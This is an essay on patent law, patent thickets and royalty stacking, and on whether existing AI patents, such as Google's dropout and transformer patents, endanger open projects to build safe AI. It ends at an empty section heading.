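# Patent Thickets and Friendly AI: Whether Open Research Can Proceed Under Existing Patents

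## What a patent forbids and what a patent thicket is

A patent is a government grant that lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Inventors can patent some software and some machine-learning methods, though it is disputed how many of those patents would survive a court challenge. An advanced AI system combines many methods, and different companies and universities may own patents on different parts of it. Anyone who hopes to build safe AI in the open, perhaps through a non-profit, therefore has reason to ask whether the work would infringe a patent and what would happen if it did.

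The older name for the goal of such projects is Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set out the idea in a book-length 2001 paper, *Creating Friendly AI*. The term meant advanced AI that is designed to benefit people and continues to do so as it grows more capable. Most researchers now call this work AI alignment or, more broadly, AI safety. Much of it consists of particular techniques for training and testing models, such as training on human ratings, and a patent can describe such a technique.

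### Claims and the all-elements rule

Most of a patent document is description. The part that counts in a dispute is the list of numbered sentences at the end, the claims, each of which defines something that others may not do without permission. A claim consists of several elements (lawyers also say "limitations"). Suppose that a company holds a patent with the following claim, which is invented for illustration:

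> 1. A method of training a language model, comprising: (a) generating at least two answers to a prompt with the language model; (b) scoring each answer with a second model trained on human ratings; and (c) adjusting the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce the higher-scoring answer.

A laboratory that does (a), (b) and (c) infringes. A laboratory that asks people to score the answers directly, with no second model, does not literally infringe, because it never performs (b). The University of Iowa textbook chapter *Claim Construction and Infringement* compares the elements to the stars in a constellation. The test is whether every star is there, regardless of how similar the overall picture looks. "Comprising" in a claim means "including at least", so a laboratory that performs all three steps and adds a fourth, such as a check for dangerous answers, still infringes. A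 long claim with many elements is usually easier to avoid than a short one, because leaving out any one element is enough to avoid literal infringement.

Before a court can compare anything with the claim, it has to decide what the claim's words mean, a step called claim construction. It may have to decide, for example, whether "a second model" includes another copy of the same model, or whether "human ratings" include ratings from a program that imitates human raters. The meaning of one such term decides many disputes. Courts construe claims only when a dispute is before them, so a laboratory that reads the claim in advance has to guess what its terms cover.

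Avoiding the exact words of a claim is not always enough either. Under the doctrine of equivalents, a court can find infringement when a method replaces a claimed element with an equivalent. In a leading US case, *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), Hilton Davis had a patent on purifying dye by filtering it at a pH from about 6.0 to 9.0. Warner-Jenkinson filtered at a pH of 5.0, and a jury still found infringement. The Supreme Court kept the doctrine but required courts to look for an identical or equivalent counterpart to each element, rather than compare the processes as a whole. A patent owner who narrowed a claim to get it past the patent office also generally cannot use the doctrine to recover what it gave up. In the training example, the dispute would be over whether direct human scores are equivalent to a second model's scores, and a lawyer could make a reasonable case for either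 side.

### Who infringes, where and for how long

A person can infringe a patent without selling anything. Under section 271 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Infringement of patent*, anyone who makes, uses, offers to sell or sells a patented invention in the United States without authority, or imports it into the country, infringes the patent. A non-profit laboratory that ran the three steps once on its own computers and gave the results away would infringe by using the method, unless a research exemption covered it.

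Inventing a method independently does not prevent liability for patent infringement. *Copying in Patent Law* (Cotropia and Lemley, 2008) describes infringement as a strict-liability offence, meaning that neither the defendant's intent nor their awareness of the patent affects the initial question of liability. Warner-Jenkinson, for instance, learned of its rival's patent only after it had begun using its own process commercially.

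Defendants who developed their products independently may well be common. Cotropia and Lemley examined 193 complaints and 1,871 reported decisions. Plaintiffs alleged copying in 10.9% of the complaints, and courts found it in 1.76% of the decisions. In computing and software, plaintiffs alleged copying in fewer than 3% of cases. These figures are consistent with most software defendants having developed their products themselves, but they cannot establish it, because plaintiffs who do not have to prove copying have less reason to allege it.

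Vermont's *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement* proposed excusing anyone who creates an invention before receiving notice that somebody else already has. US law offers a much narrower defence for prior commercial use, in section 273 of the U.S. Code. The defendant must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, a commercial use in good faith at least a year before the patent's effective filing date, or before the inventor's public disclosure if that came earlier. A non-profit laboratory that works for the public's benefit may count its own use as commercial for this purpose. But the defence then protects only continued, noncommercial use by and in that laboratory, which cannot license the defence to people who download its code. This is a serious gap for a project that exists so that others can use its code.

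A group can also be liable for infringement by those downstream users. Inducement means actively encouraging someone else to infringe, and Cotropia and Lemley explain that it requires knowledge of the patent and intent to encourage the infringement. A group that published training code with instructions for running all three steps might therefore induce infringement if it knew of the patent, but ordinarily not if it had never heard of it. Contributory infringement means selling a component or material known to be specially made for infringing use. It excludes staple goods with substantial other uses, so a chip maker does not become liable merely because a customer runs a patented training method on an ordinary graphics processor. Because the statute's wording on contributory infringement covers those who sell or offer to sell, a project that gives its software away is more likely to be accused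 of inducement.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, patent rights apply only in the country or region that granted them and generally last 20 years from the filing date. In the United States, the owner must also pay maintenance fees to keep a patent in force, according to the government guide *What is a Patent*. A patent application filed in 2017 can therefore produce rights that last until 2037, which is a very long time in machine learning.

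Training abroad avoids only some of the patent risk. A team that runs the three steps in a country where the company holds no patent does not infringe there. But under Section 271, people can infringe by importing into the United States, or selling or using there, a product made by a process patented in the US. The wording suits chemicals better than a file of trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the section limits the remedies against noncommercial use. It is unclear how far it threatens a model that anyone can download for free.

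### What a court can order

An owner who wins may get money, an order to stop, or both. The money compensates for the infringement, often as a reasonable royalty, and the court may increase it up to three times. The Supreme Court set the present standard for such increases in *Halo v. Pulse*. Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Halo Electronics, Inc. v. Pulse Electronics, Inc* (2016), explains that the owner must show "egregious" conduct beyond typical infringement, but only on the balance of probabilities. Another law firm's note, Knobbe Martens' *U.S. Supreme Court Relaxes Standard for Awarding Enhanced Damages for Patent Infringement*, says the inquiry now focuses on the infringer's subjective intent. Knowing about a patent does not by itself make infringement egregious, but an engineer who knew of the patent and went ahead is in a worse position than one who had never seen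 it. A team that searches for patents before it starts work may therefore be creating evidence against itself.

For a project with little money, an injunction (a court order to stop) is probably a greater danger than damages, since it can end the work even where the damages would be small. Before 2006, a US patent owner who won in court could nearly count on getting an injunction, because the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, followed a general rule that courts would issue a permanent one once they had found the patent valid and infringed.

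The Supreme Court ended that rule in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange held a patent on an electronic marketplace, tried and failed to agree a licence with eBay, sued, and won before a jury. The trial judge refused an injunction, in part because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not practise them itself. The Federal Circuit reversed. The Supreme Court faulted both courts for relying on broad categories, and held that a patent owner must satisfy the same test as other plaintiffs who seek a permanent injunction. The owner has to show:

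- that it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- that money and other legal remedies are inadequate to compensate for that injury;
- that the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction;
- that an injunction would not disserve the public interest.

Injunctions became harder to get because the patent owner now has to prove what courts had more or less presumed. A manufacturer that loses customers to an infringer can argue that money cannot make up for the loss. That argument is harder for a firm that lives on licence fees, because it has in effect already put a price on its patent. Justice Kennedy, in a concurring opinion that three other justices joined, wrote that such firms can use the threat of an injunction to charge exorbitant fees, and that damages may well suffice where the invention is a small component of a larger product. One training step in a large AI system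 looks like such a component.

The protection has limits. The Court noted that university researchers and independent inventors who prefer to license their patents may still qualify for an injunction. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two colleagues, stressed that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since at least the early 19th century. An AI safety project could argue that an injunction would harm the public interest, but *eBay* does not guarantee that a judge would agree.

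### Copyright, trade secrets and contract

Companies also protect AI systems by means other than patents, and an outsider's freedom depends on which of them applies.

Copyright covers the expression of an idea, such as the source code that a company's programmers wrote for a training method, so another team may write its own code for the same method. Producing OSS, a handbook on running open-source software projects, explains that a project in trouble over copyright can rewrite the offending code and keep the algorithm, while a patent applies no matter who writes the code or in what programming language. This contrast is sound, but the handbook exaggerates when it calls a patent "a blanket injunction against implementing a certain idea", given the all-elements rule and the outcome of *eBay*.

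Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps confidential, which might include the exact mixture of data on which a company trained its model. An employee who takes that recipe to a rival in breach of confidence breaks the law. However, as the Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), trade secret law does not protect against independent invention or reverse engineering, which means starting from a finished product and working back to the process behind it. A rival may therefore use the same mixture if it finds it through its own experiments. A patent does cover independent invention, and in return the inventor must disclose the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A company therefore has to choose between a patent and secrecy for any one method.

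A contract binds the people who agree to it. A company might let outsiders use its model on condition that they do not train a competing model on its answers. A researcher who accepts those terms and then trains such a model breaches the contract, even if the company has no patents. Someone who never accepted the terms has not breached the contract, but could still infringe the company's patents.

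### Thickets and the anticommons

A builder who faces a single patent can take a licence, or drop or replace one element of the claim. In a patent thicket, many patents with different owners overlap on one product, and the builder must license or avoid all of them. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) calls this "a dense web of overlapping intellectual property rights" and gives the example of semiconductors, where a manufacturer can potentially infringe hundreds of patents with one product. An AI developer would be in a similar position if separate owners had patents on ways of filtering a system's training data, arranging its network, training it on ratings and running it for users. Holding a patent would not give the developer permission to use what others have patented, because a patent confers only a right to exclude.

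Thickets are more dangerous because patents can take years to issue. Shapiro observed that a company may design a product and put it into large-scale production before a patent that covers it issues. With earlier warning, the company might easily have designed around the patent. Once production has started, a change is costly, so the patent owner can demand far more than the invention was worth at the design stage. Economists call this hold-up. An AI developer would face it if they learned of a patent on a training step after paying for the whole training run.

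An anticommons is a resource that people underuse because too many owners can each block its use. Shapiro took the idea from Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg, who applied it to biotechnology patents in 1998. They described it as the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource, such as a fishing ground, because nobody has the right to keep others out. A patent thicket is a pattern of ownership that can lead to an anticommons but need not. Owners can let one another use their patents through a cross-licence, or offer them to everyone as a package. If they do neither, the separate royalties add up (royalty stacking), and some products may never appear.

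Shapiro assumed that patents were forming thickets in these industries and asked how companies could get through them, but did not measure how common or harmful thickets are. The analysis also concerned commercial products. Shapiro saw no great cause for alarm in basic research, because the "royalty" that a scientist owes to earlier work is often just a citation. An open AI project fits neither category well, because it publishes its findings like a research group but also releases software that thousands of people may run like a commercial product.

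## The case that overlapping patents endanger an open project to build safe AI

Programmers were arguing against overlapping patents a decade before Shapiro wrote about them. Much of the argument came from the League for Programming Freedom, a US group that campaigned to abolish software patents. Its 1990 position paper, *Software Patents*, names Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, as members. By 1994 the group had over 600 members, according to *Software Patents: An Industry at Risk*, its submission to the US Patent Office. Later writers extended the League's argument to machine learning, and much of it applies even more strongly to a project that gives its work away.

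### The programmers' case

The League for Programming Freedom's *Against Software Patents* (1992), prepared by Richard Stallman and Simson Garfinkel, compares the cost of designing a program with that of designing a car. Two good programmers might write a program with 100,000 components in a year for less than $100,000. A car has a similar number of components and costs tens of millions of dollars to design, yet the program may use just as many patentable techniques. At thousands of dollars per patent search, checking hundreds of techniques could cost over a million dollars, more than ten times the cost of writing the program. The comparison still applies to a small group writing software to test or adjust AI models, but less so to a company training a leading model, because the computing bill makes that project more like designing a car.

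Paying for the searches would not make a project safe either. In *Software Patents*, a talk at Cambridge, Stallman (2002) described a patent on recalculating a spreadsheet's cells in the right order. A search for "spreadsheet" would have missed it, because the patent never used the word and described a "method of compiling formulas into object code". Searches also miss recent applications, which stay secret for a time, often 18 months. Compress, a data compression program from 1984, used an algorithm its programmer had taken from a journal. The US issued a patent on that algorithm the next year, and people who distributed the program then began to receive threats.

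Stallman's GNU project, which writes free software, looked for a replacement for Compress, which used a patented algorithm. A volunteer offered one, but a week before its release Stallman happened to read a newspaper column about a new data compression patent, which turned out to cover the program. GNU dropped it and later found an unpatented algorithm, which it used in gzip. The project avoided both patents but lost a finished program and some time. The GIF image format, which used the same algorithm as Compress, was harder to replace because every browser and website already relied on it. An AI project would probably find it easier to change a private training step than a format that thousands of other people's programs rely on.

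Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, objected on more basic grounds. His *Letter to the Patent Office* (1994) reported "considerable anxiety" among computer scientists about patents on algorithms, and named Lempel-Ziv compression and RSA encryption as examples. Knuth (2009) sent the letter again, this time to the president of the European Patent Office. The letter compares patenting algorithms to patenting words, which would leave novelists unable to write without permission from the words' owners. Knuth also rejected the attempt to separate mathematical algorithms from other algorithms, since every algorithm is mathematical. He was not against patents in general and held a few on hardware. The 2009 covering letter refers to a talk that allowed for extremely unusual cases in which an algorithm might deserve a patent.

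In his 1994 letter, Knuth predicted that software patents would freeze progress at essentially its current level. Software has advanced enormously since then, so anyone who uses the letter today needs to separate its argument about building blocks from its failed forecast.

In *Eliminate Software Patents*, David Wheeler (2008) argued that any sizeable program must use millions of "inventions", so software patents create a "thicket" in which "no one can legally develop software". The number is plausible if every small trick counts as an invention, but it doesn't follow that this would make all software development illegal. Most of those tricks are old or were never patented, and the all-elements rule narrows the patents that remain. Wheeler's conclusion depends on how many claims in force a typical program infringes, which he did not estimate.

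These views had opponents from the start. The League's first example of an absurd patent covered displaying parts of several strings of text on one screen. Its owner, Paul Heckel, who had sued Apple over it, replied with *Debunking the Software Patent Myths*, a general defence of software patents. Paul Graham, an investor in start-ups, took a third position. Atwood's *The Pernicious Issue of Software Patents* quotes him as saying that patents do not affect software innovation much either way, and that start-ups should ignore other companies' patents. This contradicts Wheeler less than it seems to, because a start-up may infringe several patents and still be wise to ignore them if the owners are unlikely to enforce them. Anyone arguing that patents endanger an open project must therefore give a reason to think that the owners would enforce them.

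### From software to machine learning

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, applied the argument to AI in September 2017. It pointed to Google's patent on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one part. Google could in principle forbid everyone else to use dropout until 2032. EFF warned that patents on such fundamental techniques could "fragment development and hold up advances in AI".

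The full post, which Techdirt reprinted as *Stupid Patent Of The Month* (2017), was more concerned with narrower patents that apply a well-known technique to a particular subject. It criticised the food company Hampton Creek's patent on using machine learning to analyse proteins. One claim covered the general method, and others added standard algorithms such as decision trees and clustering. EFF said the patent read like the contents page of an introductory textbook. Someone could do the same in AI safety, for example by claiming the use of a standard classifier to detect deceptive answers. EFF expected an arms race in which even companies doing routine work patent it, but conceded that the Hampton Creek claims were long and therefore easier to avoid.

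A few months later, EFF's chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, predicted that within five to ten years patent trolls would be "popping up everywhere" with claims to machine-learning techniques that universities and companies were then inventing and mostly publishing openly (Saez 2018, *Patenting Artificial Intelligence Might Hamper Progress, EFF Says*). Most of that window, 2023 to 2028, has already passed.

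Eckersley worried about firms that make their money from patents, while Bharath Ramsundar, a machine-learning researcher, worried more about the large AI companies. His *Software Patents are Obsolete in the Age of AI* observed that Google had applied for many patents that amount to using a certain kind of neural network for a certain problem, although students with six months' training could build prototypes of what they cover, often with Google's own free tools. He warned that the whole ecosystem of machine-learning software could collapse if Google, Facebook or Microsoft decided to enforce its patents. He acknowledged that Google had not tried to do so, but thought no one could predict what it would do if it fell on hard times.

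A patent owner that has ignored infringers for ten years may change its mind, or sell the patents to a firm with no reason to be lenient. But Ramsundar gave no evidence that this was likely, and a company that sued the users of its own free tools would lose much of the goodwill it gained by releasing them. Ramsundar also speculated that corporations might own parts of the "thought" process of future intelligent machines. Since patents expire, this could happen only if such machines arrive within two decades of the filings.

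### Ownership and openness in the early Friendly AI debate

The first planners of Friendly AI had to decide whether to build it in the open. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an open-source project, with Linux as one of the models. The goal was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that no single group could afford to write and test one, and that good ideas would attract volunteers. Under the plan, the project might move to Australia or even China if it faced hostile legislation. Moving would also have avoided some of the risk from US patents.

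Yudkowsky soon gave up the open-source plan. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, a note at the top of the document explained that a private research team would design the seed AI, because a better understanding of the problem suggested it might need fewer resources. The institute was a charity that intended to build the system itself. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave the charity's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the first AI to surpass human intelligence.

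The question came up again in April 2001, when Arctic Fox (2001), a member of the Extropians mailing list for futurists, pointed readers to discussions of an open-source seed AI on a second list, SL4. The same message quotes Adrian Tymes, who had urged Yudkowsky to publish notes detailed enough for somebody else to build the system. Tymes argued that a complex project never gets finished if one person keeps it private, and that other readers would notice what was missing. That July, Yudkowsky (2001) answered a similar question with three reasons against open source, none of which concerned patents. He argued that open source works best for something programmers already understand, as they understood Unix before Linux. It also needs running code that does something impressive, which an AI might not have for a long time. Finally, it suits loosely connected volunteers, whereas the early work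 on an AI would need a very close team. He added that the institute might still open some of its tools.

Patents came up in an Extropian thread called "Who Owns The Singularity?", where Molloy (2001) wrote that whichever corporation ended up with the patents would get them by buying the right AI companies, and would not need to understand AI at all. The remark is about who would profit, and does not argue that patents could block a safe project. A few days earlier in the thread, in a passage that Butler (2001) quoted, Tymes had called the cost of being sued without good cause one of the biggest factors stifling American research, but that complaint was about lawsuits in general. It is unclear who first connected patents with the prospects of Friendly AI.

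Others on the list treated ownership as a moral question. Eugen Leitl told Yudkowsky that a seed AI would belong to whoever made it. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that making an AI is different from putting a personal stamp on it, and that the result could be the same as if any other competent group had built it. A patent owner could agree with Yudkowsky and still demand a licence.

Ben Goertzel, another AI developer of the period, began with a closed design and later moved towards openness. Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, invited SL4 readers to help build a seed AI from an unpublished 300-page manuscript. In 2008 his company and the Singularity Institute provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project based on Novamente code. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a political case for openness in *Open Source AI*. He expected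 fierce public argument over AI and thought that open designs would encourage cooperation, because people could see that they and experts they trusted had a part in the decisions. He also criticised the Singularity Institute's attitude to public opinion.

A company worried that its training method infringes a patent can keep the method secret and hope the patent's owner never finds out. A project cannot hide its methods this way if, as Hibbard argues, openness is part of what makes it safe.

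### Why ten owners charge more than one

The League tried to estimate the burden of many patents. One firm was demanding 5% of the sales of every major spreadsheet program for a single patent, so the seller of a program that infringed 20 such patents could owe the entire sale price. This estimate assumes that each owner would demand 5% regardless of how many other owners there were. Shapiro modeled owners who set their own royalties, using a result that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Cournot showed that if one monopolist sold copper and another sold zinc to a maker of brass, brass would cost more and the monopolists would make less money than if a single firm sold both metals.

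A simple example shows why. Suppose that builders of some AI system differ in how much they would pay for the patented methods, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the total royalty is R, the share of builders who go ahead is

Q = 1 − R.

Granting a licence costs an owner nothing. A single owner of all the patents earns R(1 − R), which is greatest when R = 1/2. Half the builders then go ahead, and the owner earns 1/4.

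Now divide the patents among n owners, each of whom sets a royalty without consulting the rest. Take one owner who charges r while the others charge S between them. This owner earns r(1 − S − r), which is greatest when 1 − S − 2r = 0, or r = 1 − S − r. The right-hand side is 1 minus the total royalty, so r = 1 − R. The same holds for every owner, so all of them charge the same amount and R = nr. Substituting gives r = 1 − nr, and therefore

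r = 1/(n + 1), R = n/(n + 1), Q = 1/(n + 1).

| Number of owners | Royalty to each | Total royalty | Share of builders who go ahead | Income of all owners together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

When ten owners each charge a royalty of 1/11, the total is 10/11 and only one builder in eleven goes ahead. Together, the owners earn a third of what a single owner would. This happens because an owner who raises a royalty keeps all the extra income from the builders who remain, while the other nine share the loss from those who give up. If the ten offered one package at 1/2, they would earn more and over five times as many builders would proceed. Shapiro therefore favoured package licences and patent pools.

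Shapiro summarised the general result as a markup N times the monopoly markup, where N is the number of patent owners. That assumes buyers' sensitivity to price stays the same, but it usually increases as the price rises. In the example, going from one owner to ten less than doubles the total royalty, from 0.50 to 0.91.

A free project earns nothing from each copy, so it loses money on any per-copy royalty. In the model's example, it is among the builders whose value is close to 0, and even a single patent owner charging 1/2 excludes it. The important question for such a project is whether every owner will let it use the patents for free, or for a small fixed fee that a donor could pay.

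### Fifty licences

Suppose a project needs 50 licences and has a 98% chance of getting each one on acceptable terms. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the chance for each licence is 90%, the chance of getting all 50 falls to about 0.5%. To have a 90% chance of getting them all, the project would need about a 99.8% chance with each owner. A project can therefore fail even if nearly every patent owner is willing to grant a licence on acceptable terms.

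Heller and Eisenberg gave three reasons why patent owners may fail to agree on a deal that would leave everybody better off. Bargaining takes time and money, which is hard to justify when nobody yet knows which project will succeed. Owners also have different aims, as when a university wants to spread a discovery and a company wants to protect a product. And people tend to overestimate the value of their own patents relative to others'. All three reasons would apply to AI, where universities, start-ups and very large companies work on the same methods.

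Both calculations assume that the project needs every patent. Shapiro stated this assumption for the royalty model, noting that the thicket is "far less of a problem" if a manufacturer can choose among designs covered by different owners' patents, although hold-up can still occur. The calculations also assume that the patents are valid and that their owners would enforce them. Dropping these assumptions can change the answer greatly. For example, if the project can replace 40 of the 50 methods, it needs only ten licences, and its chance of getting them all rises to about 82%.

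The result also depends on the assumption that owners decide independently. They may share a practice of ignoring non-profit research, which would put the chance of clearing all 50 well above 36%. Or an owner who learns that the other 49 have agreed may hold out for more, which lowers the chance. The figures of 50 licences and 98% are illustrative. The calculation shows how a thicket could stop a project, but it cannot show that this would happen, because no count of this kind exists for a real AI safety project.

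### Why an open project is more exposed

A patent owner has to discover infringement before it can act. A company that runs the three steps of the invented claim on training a language model on its own servers releases at most a finished model, and an outsider may be unable to tell how the company trained it. But an open project publishes its training code, so the owner's lawyer can find the line that performs each step and the date it was added.

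Publishing a method also has a legal benefit, because the publication can count against anyone who later tries to patent the method, but it has to appear early enough. The League described "backing store", a way of saving the hidden part of a window so that the computer can restore it quickly. Programmers at MIT used it in their Lisp Machine computers but thought it too obvious to write up. A manual finally mentioned it one week after AT&T had applied for a patent on it. AT&T later threatened companies that distributed the X Window System, free software that MIT had meant every developer to be able to use.

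The X Window System is the closest precedent here for an open AI project. MIT, a non-profit institution, gave away the software, and a patent owner pursued the companies that passed it on. The League concluded that patents seemed to have thwarted MIT's aim. That conclusion was premature, because the threat, though real, did not stop the project, and the system remained the standard way of displaying windows on Unix and Linux computers for decades.

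An open project also has little to bargain with. Large companies collect patents so that they can countersue any rival that sues them, and they then sign cross-licences. Stallman cited a 1990 article in IBM's own magazine that valued the company's access to other firms' patents at about ten times the royalties it collected on its own 9,000 patents. A newcomer without patents has no such access and must pay what the established companies ask. A project that publishes everything and patents nothing will stay in that position. But even IBM's patents offer little protection against a firm that only enforces patents, because such a firm sells no products that could infringe them.

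The cost of a defence is another danger. Wheeler reported that a firm called Eon-Net sued many companies and offered to settle for between $25,000 and $75,000. One defendant, Flagstar, spent over $600,000 just to get through claim construction. It kept fighting, and the courts made Eon-Net pay sanctions and legal fees, but most of the companies Eon-Net accused had settled early. A volunteer project probably could not afford either to settle or to fight. Stallman described a family business that made gambling machines and received a demand to shut down over a patent on networked games. The patent looked obvious to Stallman, and a judge might have agreed, but the owner could not afford to go to court and closed the business.

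The same lack of money gives the project some protection, since a firm that sues for money has little reason to choose a defendant without any. Fear of bad publicity may restrain other patent owners. When the encryption program PGP appeared as free software, the owners of the patents on public-key encryption did not suppress it as they had suppressed others, and Stallman supposed that they feared the publicity. They did restrict it to noncommercial use, which limited its spread. Patent owners might similarly leave the researchers on an open AI project alone and pursue the companies that adopt their work. That would still be a serious loss for a project meant to get safer methods into general use.

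### The argument as numbered premises

None of these writers set out the whole case for an open AI safety project. Put together, their arguments run as follows.

1. An advanced AI system combines many methods, and inventors can patent such methods, including methods of making the system safer.
2. Many separate owners hold these patents, and no affordable search will find all of them before the work begins.
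3. Some of the patents are valid and in force, and they cover methods that the project can neither drop nor replace.
4. The project infringes them even if it invented the methods independently or found them in published papers, and no research exemption excuses it.
5. The project is unlikely to obtain every licence it needs, because it has no revenue for royalties and one refusal is enough to block it.
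6. Owners can see the infringement in the project's published code, and the project has neither patents with which to sue back nor money for a defence.
7. At least one owner will choose to enforce a patent against the project or against the people who use its software, and the threat or the court's order will be enough to stop them.
8. Richer developers, who have patents to trade and can keep their methods secret, will be able to continue.
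9. Therefore existing patents seriously endanger an open project to build safe AI, and give closed developers an advantage over it.

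## The case that patents rarely stop research, and the studies behind it

People who doubt this argument mostly doubt premise 7, that an owner will enforce a patent and that enforcement will stop the project. They can point to the history of AI. The number of patents granted each year in the class that includes neural networks and machine learning rose from 426 in 2008 to more than 32,000 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026), a commentary by the patent lawyer Alexis Cohen. Over the same years, machine learning grew from a research specialty into a very large industry.

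Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a working paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, also observed that AI had attracted massive investment although it was uncertain which AI inventions anyone could patent, and that people around the world could use the newest techniques through free open-source tools. This suggested to them that innovation in AI does not depend on being able to patent it. The same facts lend some support to both this claim and the separate claim that patents do no harm.

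AI's rapid growth gives this case only limited support. A field can grow quickly even while patents slow it down or shut out a few small projects that nobody hears about. The growth may also have come from things that nobody can patent. In *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant attributed much of AI's progress to more hardware and longer training, and argued that the idea of training for longer is by itself too abstract to patent. If that is right, the growth is weak evidence about a project that needs one particular patented method.

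### Defensive patenting

Calvin and Leung wanted to explain why companies that published their AI research and gave away their tools were also collecting patents. Google, Amazon and Facebook had urged the Supreme Court in 2014 to make abstract software patents harder to get. The main explanation was defensive patenting, which means collecting patents to use in countersuits. Suzanne Michel, a senior patent lawyer at Google, described the result in 2013 as "mutually assured destruction". She said a company could not opt out by declaring itself open-source, because everyone else was building a portfolio.

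If Google sued another large company over a machine-learning patent, that company could countersue over patents on phones, online shopping or self-driving cars, since Google works in all these areas. Such portfolios are expensive. In 2011, at the height of the smartphone lawsuits, Google paid $12 billion for Motorola, and market analysts thought it mainly wanted the patents. At the rates Calvin and Leung list, a large company paid $12,600 in maintenance fees to keep one US patent in force for its full term, and Google had more than 50,000 active patents.

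A simple inequality describes the owner's decision. Suing pays only if

D > C + L + R,

where D is the money or market advantage the owner expects to win, C is its own legal costs, L is its expected loss from a countersuit, and R is the damage to its reputation. The entries below are rough judgements, but they show how much depends on who is suing whom.

| Patent owner | Target | Possible gain (D) | Countersuit (L) | Reputation (R) |
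|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | Another large AI company | High | High | Moderate |
| Large AI company | Open non-profit project | Low | None | High |
| Patent assertion entity | Large AI company | High | None | Low |
| Patent assertion entity | Open non-profit project | Low | None | Low |

Mutual deterrence protects large companies from one another, but not from patent assertion entities, firms that only enforce patents. It also doesn't protect an open project that has no patents, which has to rely on being a poor target and on large companies caring about their reputations.

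Calvin and Leung described two pressures that would make companies care. AI companies compete for researchers who want to publish and share their work. Apple found that its well-known secrecy put off top machine-learning researchers, and in 2017 it launched a journal for their findings. Companies also release free tools to attract customers to their paid cloud services, so the goodwill of the tools' users is worth money to them.

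This was the industry in 2020, before ChatGPT made language models a large business, and Calvin and Leung did not assume that companies would keep avoiding lawsuits. In one of their three scenarios, a single large company starts suing and the others follow. They suggested that IBM might sue first, because it had many AI patents and a struggling core business. Spokespeople for Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had said that they held patents defensively, but Facebook and IBM had made no such commitment.

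### Google's dropout and transformer patents

Two Google patents test this account. The first, *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016), is the dropout patent that worried EFF. Claim 1 covers training a network of several layers in which the computer uses set probabilities to decide which units to switch off for each training example. The claim is short and covers many kinds of network, so the surest way to avoid it is to train without dropout. Google filed the full application in August 2013, so the patent should last until August 2033 if Google pays the fees, a year longer than EFF calculated. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Activates 'Dropout' Patent, Neural Network Engineers To Be On Alert?* reported that practitioners had long considered the method public knowledge.

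The second patent concerns the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) claims a network whose decoder, the part that produces the output, uses self-attention. For each position in the output so far, the decoder derives a "query" from that position and "keys" and "values" from the positions available to it, then combines them to update its representation of that position. This lets a model use earlier words when it produces the next one.

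Claim 1 of Google's 2020 patent does not mention an encoder, the component that reads the input, although one participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the patent explicitly covered only models with both an encoder and a decoder. On that reading, the patent would not cover GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that has only a decoder. Claim 1 does require the decoder to receive a representation of every item in an input sequence, and a court would have to decide whether a prompt fed straight into a decoder-only model meets that requirement. Google also applied for a separate patent on the decoder-only design, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot*, a page on one of the inventors, lists it among the inventor's granted patents, the most recent of which dates from July 2025.

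There are no known news reports of Google suing anyone over its patents on dropout or the transformer. Google may have demanded licences privately without leaving a public trace. But thousands of groups have published transformer code, and if Google had tried to stop them, some would surely have complained in public.

Google's restraint towards OpenAI is harder to explain by deterrence. OpenAI built its business on transformers and became one of Google's main rivals. Yet as late as 2025 it had only 35 patent filings worldwide, according to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, while Google's parent company had thousands of patents. OpenAI could hardly have deterred Google by threatening a countersuit. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, might have done so, since it held more US machine-learning patents than any other company between 2000 and 2015. Google may also have doubted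 that its patents would survive in court, or feared the reaction of its own researchers. The reason matters to an open project, which would have as few patents as OpenAI and probably no backer like Microsoft.

Google could also change its mind. US law generally allows a patent owner to claim damages for the previous six years of infringement, so an owner who waits does not lose the whole claim. Cohen counted only 53 US lawsuits filed in 2025 over patents in the neural-network class, but expects many more, because smartphone lawsuits also did not increase sharply until several years after the phones went on sale. Google's restraint also does not bind other owners, such as the Texas company that sued OpenAI over "attention" patents in November 2026, as Weld (2026) reported in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Attention Patent Infringement Claims*.

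### Why engineers avoid reading patents

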